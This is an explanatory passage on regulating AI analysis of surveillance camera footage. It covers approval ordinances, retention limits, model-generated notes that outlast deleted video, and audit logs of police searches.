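Rules about who can connect to a camera apply whichever model analyzes the footage. In American cities such as Oakland and Seattle, the council has to approve police surveillance technology. An ordinance that covered only purchases would miss a free model that officers download onto computers they already have, so ordinances also need to cover new uses of existing equipment. City rules don't bind federal agencies, which may be able to get the same footage from the camera's owner or from a company that stores it.

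To control who watches its citizens, a government has to keep cameras secure as well as decide who has permission to use them. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group found flaws in camera streaming services and used them to access people's live feeds.

Limits on how long agencies may keep the data can prevent them from reconstructing someone's past. New Hampshire's unusually strict law on number-plate readers requires police to delete most records within three minutes. Under European data protection guidelines, owners need a stronger justification the longer they keep security footage, especially beyond 72 hours.

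An agency can use written notes on camera footage to get around a limit that applies only to video. A model can describe each frame as it arrives, and the agency can keep the text after it deletes the footage. Notes take up so little space that storage costs give the agency little reason to delete them. Under European law, a note that can be linked to a person is itself personal data and subject to data protection rules. An American rule that mentions only "video" or "footage" might not cover notes.

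A better rule would require an agency to delete the notes, the search vectors and the footage by the same deadline, so that no notes outlast the video needed to check them. The agency could keep all three longer only for a specific investigation.

A law could also require agencies to record every search and show the record to an outside auditor. This would replace some of the monitoring that a hosted model's developer can do. 404 Media's report on what police typed into Flock's camera search shows how much such a record can reveal. An agency that runs an open model on its own computers could leave searches out of the record, so the auditor would need access to those computers too.
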